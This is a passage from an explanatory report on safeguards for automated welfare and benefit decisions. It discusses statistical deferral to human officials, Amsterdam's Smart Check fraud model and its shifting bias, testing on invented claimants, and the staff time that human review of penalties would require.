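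Combining records from several agencies would find more people, but they may disclose less, and their data could be used against them. Kela could not see social services' data, partly because of strict limits on sharing it. Without such limits, a woman may not tell her social worker about her drinking because the benefits office will read it too. A flag created for one purpose can also be used for another. In Iowa Now's *Using AI in violence prevention should put survivors first, researcher argues* (2026), Aislinn Conrad, a former child protection investigator, warns that algorithms could treat unstable housing or past contact with services as signs of risk. The refuge flag that protects Ana's payment could then count against her as a mother. Conrad recommends that survivors have a say in how agencies use such systems, learn why a system flagged them and be able to contest the flag.

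A comment box lets people report circumstances that no programmer foresaw. Sweden's tax agency takes a tax return out of automatic processing if the person has written anything under "other information". The rule is crude, but it works for such circumstances. It also takes a lot of staff time. In 2019 the agency used the equivalent of 340 full-time employees to handle these comments and simple errors such as wrong totals.

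A comment explaining why a case is exceptional has to reach the person deciding it with its meaning intact. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes an Australian visa case in which a similar explanation was lost. A tribunal had sent the protection application of a man called "Mr D" back to the Department of Home Affairs to reconsider. Another division of the tribunal then said it had no jurisdiction over the application because the tribunal had already dealt with it. The department recorded the lack of jurisdiction but not the reason, and its software cancelled his temporary visa. He was suspended from his job, and his family had no income for more than two months. An official required to read the tribunal's decision before the cancellation could have caught the mistake.

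### Statistical deferral

Flags and comment boxes depend on somebody mentioning the right fact. Statistical deferral uses past cases to estimate which new cases a person would judge better than a model, and refers those to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called this "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). They pointed out that a model's uncertainty about a case is not enough reason to defer, because an official may be just as likely to get it wrong.

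Let x stand for the recorded facts of a case. Among cases with those facts, the model is wrong with probability m(x) and an official with probability h(x). If a wrong decision does harm H and an official's time costs c, the system should defer when

H × m(x) > H × h(x) + c.

Put another way, the official's error rate must be lower than the model's by more than c/H.

Suppose a review costs €20 and the agency values the harm of wrongly stopping a payment at €2,000. Review is then worthwhile only if the official is wrong at least one percentage point less often than the model, because 20/2,000 is 1 percent. In files with contradictory records, the model might be wrong 20 percent of the time and officials 8 percent, so the system refers these cases to an official. In files that show five missed appointments, no excuse and nothing unusual, the model might be wrong 1.5 percent of the time and officials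 1 percent. That difference is only half a point, so the model decides.

If nobody has recorded the refuge, Ana's file belongs to the second group. The 1.5 percent is an average over everyone with the same recorded facts, and it may be accurate. Stopping her payment would still be a mistake, but nothing in the data distinguishes her from the claimants for whom it would be correct. Software that looks for unusual files would not help either, because her unusual circumstances do not appear in her file.

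The estimates also tend to understate the chance of error for people like her. If an earlier claimant lost her payment, left the refuge and never appealed, the agency probably recorded that decision as correct. This makes the model's error rate appear lowest among the people least able to complain.

The choice of H matters a great deal. If the agency valued the loss of a refuge place at €50,000, the official would need an advantage of only 0.04 points, and all the files in Ana's group would go to a person. At a high enough value, the rule is almost the same as having people decide every refusal. But the review is worth paying for only if the official can learn something new, for instance by phoning the claimant. An official who has only the same few facts as the model will probably make the same mistake. Much of the research on deferral uses old data and simulated experts, so it is hard to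 know how large the advantage would be in a busy benefits office.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried using a model to select social assistance applications for human review, though the aim was to find suspicious applications, not hardship. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the city's code and results, describes a careful project. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias.

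The model, called Smart Check, scored each application using 15 facts, not including the applicant's gender or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went on to further investigation. An employee then checked them, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. Investigators could ask for bank statements or visit the person's home, so being wrongly flagged was a burden.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model was fair by some measures but not by others.

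| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the last measure and harder on everyone else by the others. If groups differ in how often their applications need investigation, an imperfect model cannot make all these figures equal across groups. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases that went against the pattern of bias. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

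The city then used the retrained model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 percent more likely than men. The city carried out more investigations but was hardly any better at finding applications with problems. It shelved the project that November.

The training data caused part of the trouble because it was so unlike ordinary applications. More than half of the training cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had normally flagged about 7 percent of people. Suppose a model catches 70 percent of the problem cases and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 cases have problems, it flags 350 correctly and 150 wrongly. If only 70 have problems, it flags 49 correctly and 279 wrongly. A higher threshold would have reduced the number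 of flags, but nobody has a simple explanation for the reversed bias.

A model that looked for hardship could fail in the same way. An agency would have to train it on past exceptions, which mostly went to people who asked for one, and then use it on everybody. Amsterdam was right to begin with a test that could not hurt anyone and to stop when the results were bad. It could have learned more from the live pilot by leaving a random half of applications to caseworkers. Because the model replaced caseworkers completely, the city had no current human decisions to compare with the model's.

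### Tests on invented cases

Before launch, agencies can also test a system on invented claimants, once lawyers, caseworkers and people with experience of the benefit have agreed how each one should be treated. The most useful cases come in pairs that differ in one fact, such as Ana, who is in a refuge, and a woman with the same attendance record who has a secure home. Testers put both through the whole process, including the letters and phone calls, and check whether someone who can act on it learns about the refuge. If the system includes a language model, testers should also describe the same family in several ways, since current models' answers can change with the wording.

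Riksrevisionen found that Swedish agencies did too little to check whether automated decisions had been correct, even though they test their software thoroughly. The tax agency tests every income tax system before each tax year, and Försäkringskassan continually checks that its programs meet their requirements. But a program can meet its requirements when those requirements are wrong, as DEWR's did after the law changed from "must" to "may".

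Anyone who repeats the test after the law is amended should work out the right answers again from the new law. In Australia, the old software would have failed such a test on the first day of the new law if the test had included one invented jobseeker with no acceptable excuse but a very good reason to keep the payment. The software would have cancelled the payment without asking anyone.

Invented test cases cover only what the testers can imagine, and developers may adjust the software until it passes those particular cases. Agencies can reduce both problems by keeping some cases secret from developers and adding new ones from appeals and complaints.

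### Time, authority and a way to change the rule

Officials need time to investigate flagged cases. An agency can reserve hours for these cases and bar managers from using them for the routine queue. It can also make waiving a penalty as easy as imposing one by requiring the same number of signatures for each. The contrast between Colorado's child protection teams and Poland's job centre clerks suggests that such conditions matter. Where overrides are scarce, a worker may have to pass over a deserving case to save an override for a later one. Mr D's family went without income for so long partly because staff told him that nobody could review a decision once the department had made it.

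Automation does not guarantee that workers will use the time it saves on difficult cases. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024), in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd*, compared 800 social assistance cases from before and after four Swedish municipalities introduced software to help caseworkers. Decisions were far less generous afterwards, especially on needs outside the standard national allowance, where individual judgement counts most. Use of the software was not significantly linked to the outcome of a case, so something else may have changed at the same time.

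An agency needs a record of the reason for each exception, and someone with the power to act on it, to turn repeated exceptions into a changed rule. The record is useful only if officials enter their real reasons. The agency could, for example, require its policy team to propose a new rule or explain in writing why the old one should stay whenever officials make ten similar exceptions in three months. Kela had revised its social assistance instructions 288 times by July 2025, but Tuomola and Saikkonen found no evidence that it used its computer systems to check the quality or consistency of past decisions.

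### Social workers in design roles

In *Building and Governing AI Systems*, Yoo, Watkins and colleagues (2026) argue that social workers should hold some of the jobs in which people make these design choices. On a typical software team, a product manager decides which problem to solve first, a designer chooses the defaults, and a data scientist sets what a model predicts and when it triggers an action. Social workers usually see the product only after these decisions. Changing it then costs more, and a company that sells the same software to many agencies may never act on one agency's request.

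Developers can consult social workers without giving them any power to decide. Yoo and colleagues cite a review of 24 digital mental health tools in which clinicians took part in developing 17, but the people who would use the tools never had decision-making power. They point to an alternative in England's health service, where both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the organisation using it must appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a senior, registered clinician who is accountable for the system's safety documents. An equivalent officer in social services could refuse to approve a penalty system that had no way to take account of a refuge.

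There is little direct evidence that such roles lead to better decisions for claimants. Frontline workers disagree about what software should do. Huynh (2025), in *Front-Line Public Servants' Values and Perceptions of Process Automation in Administrative Decision-Making*, interviewed staff in Estonia and Denmark and found that those who handled benefits were generally open to more automation, while those who provided social services were sceptical. A team that hired from only one of these groups would get only one of these views, and neither group can speak for claimants, who notice different problems.

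### Ana's case in a complete design

Ana misses her fifth appointment. The software finds no listed excuse and proposes a penalty, but her payment continues because the software has no power to stop it. A deferral model would have rated her file as ordinary. The agency doesn't use one for penalties because a person looks at every proposed penalty.

The housing part of Ana's benefit goes to an organisation on the agency's list of refuges, which triggers a flag that only the officials who decide on penalties can see. The agency also contacts Ana in the way she has said is safe and asks whether losing the payment would endanger her or her children or leave them homeless. She can answer in her own words or ask for a call.

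On Thursday an official opens the file and has half an hour to review it. The flag, Ana's reply and her caseworker's original note are at the top of the screen. With Ana's permission, the official rings the refuge, which confirms that the family would lose its place if the payment stopped. The law allows the agency to stop the payment but does not require it to. The official records that stopping it would make three people homeless over a missed meeting, keeps the payment going and changes Ana's next appointment to a phone call.

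If the law said "must" and had no hardship clause, the official could only make sure the facts were right, help Ana find other support and report the problem.

The official records the reason as "loss of refuge place". It is the tenth such case in three months, so the policy team has to respond. It proposes that nobody living in a refuge should lose the whole payment for missing appointments. Before the new rule starts, testers rerun Ana's case alongside the case of a woman who has fled her home and is sleeping on her cousin's sofa. The new rule does not cover this woman, and her payment record shows nothing unusual, so she is protected only if she answers the agency's question or the official thinks to ask.

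### What the safeguards cost

The staff time needed depends mostly on how common the penalty is. Australia's 985 unlawful cancellations took place over 27 months, or about 36 a month, so an extra half hour on each would have taken 18 hours a month nationwide. But providers issued 618,000 suspension notices in a single quarter. Half an hour on each would take 309,000 hours, or the full-time work of more than 750 officials. An agency that does not have the staff for this could suspend fewer people, or give everyone several days to respond before payments stop.

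Hiring helps only slowly. Försäkringskassan's workforce grew by about 750 in 2025, but experienced staff had to spend time training the newcomers, and the agency expects to run short of funds from 2027. It also sees little room for further large-scale automation, because its IT systems are old and it has already automated the benefits with the most cases. An agency that adds a pause without adding staff may delay first payments to people with no income in order to protect people who already have one.

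Exceptions will go more often to people who know how to ask for them. A flag or a plain question reduces this advantage, because the claimant does not have to know that an exception exists. A question helps less if the claimant cannot read it or is afraid to answer it.

Some people will invent a hardship to avoid a penalty. The agency can check a sample of claims, as the Swedish agency did with parental benefit, without demanding proof from everyone, but it will have to accept some false claims. How many it should accept depends on how the harm of accepting a false claim compares with the harm of rejecting a true one. Paying a month's benefit to someone who invented a story does much less harm than making a family lose its place in a refuge.
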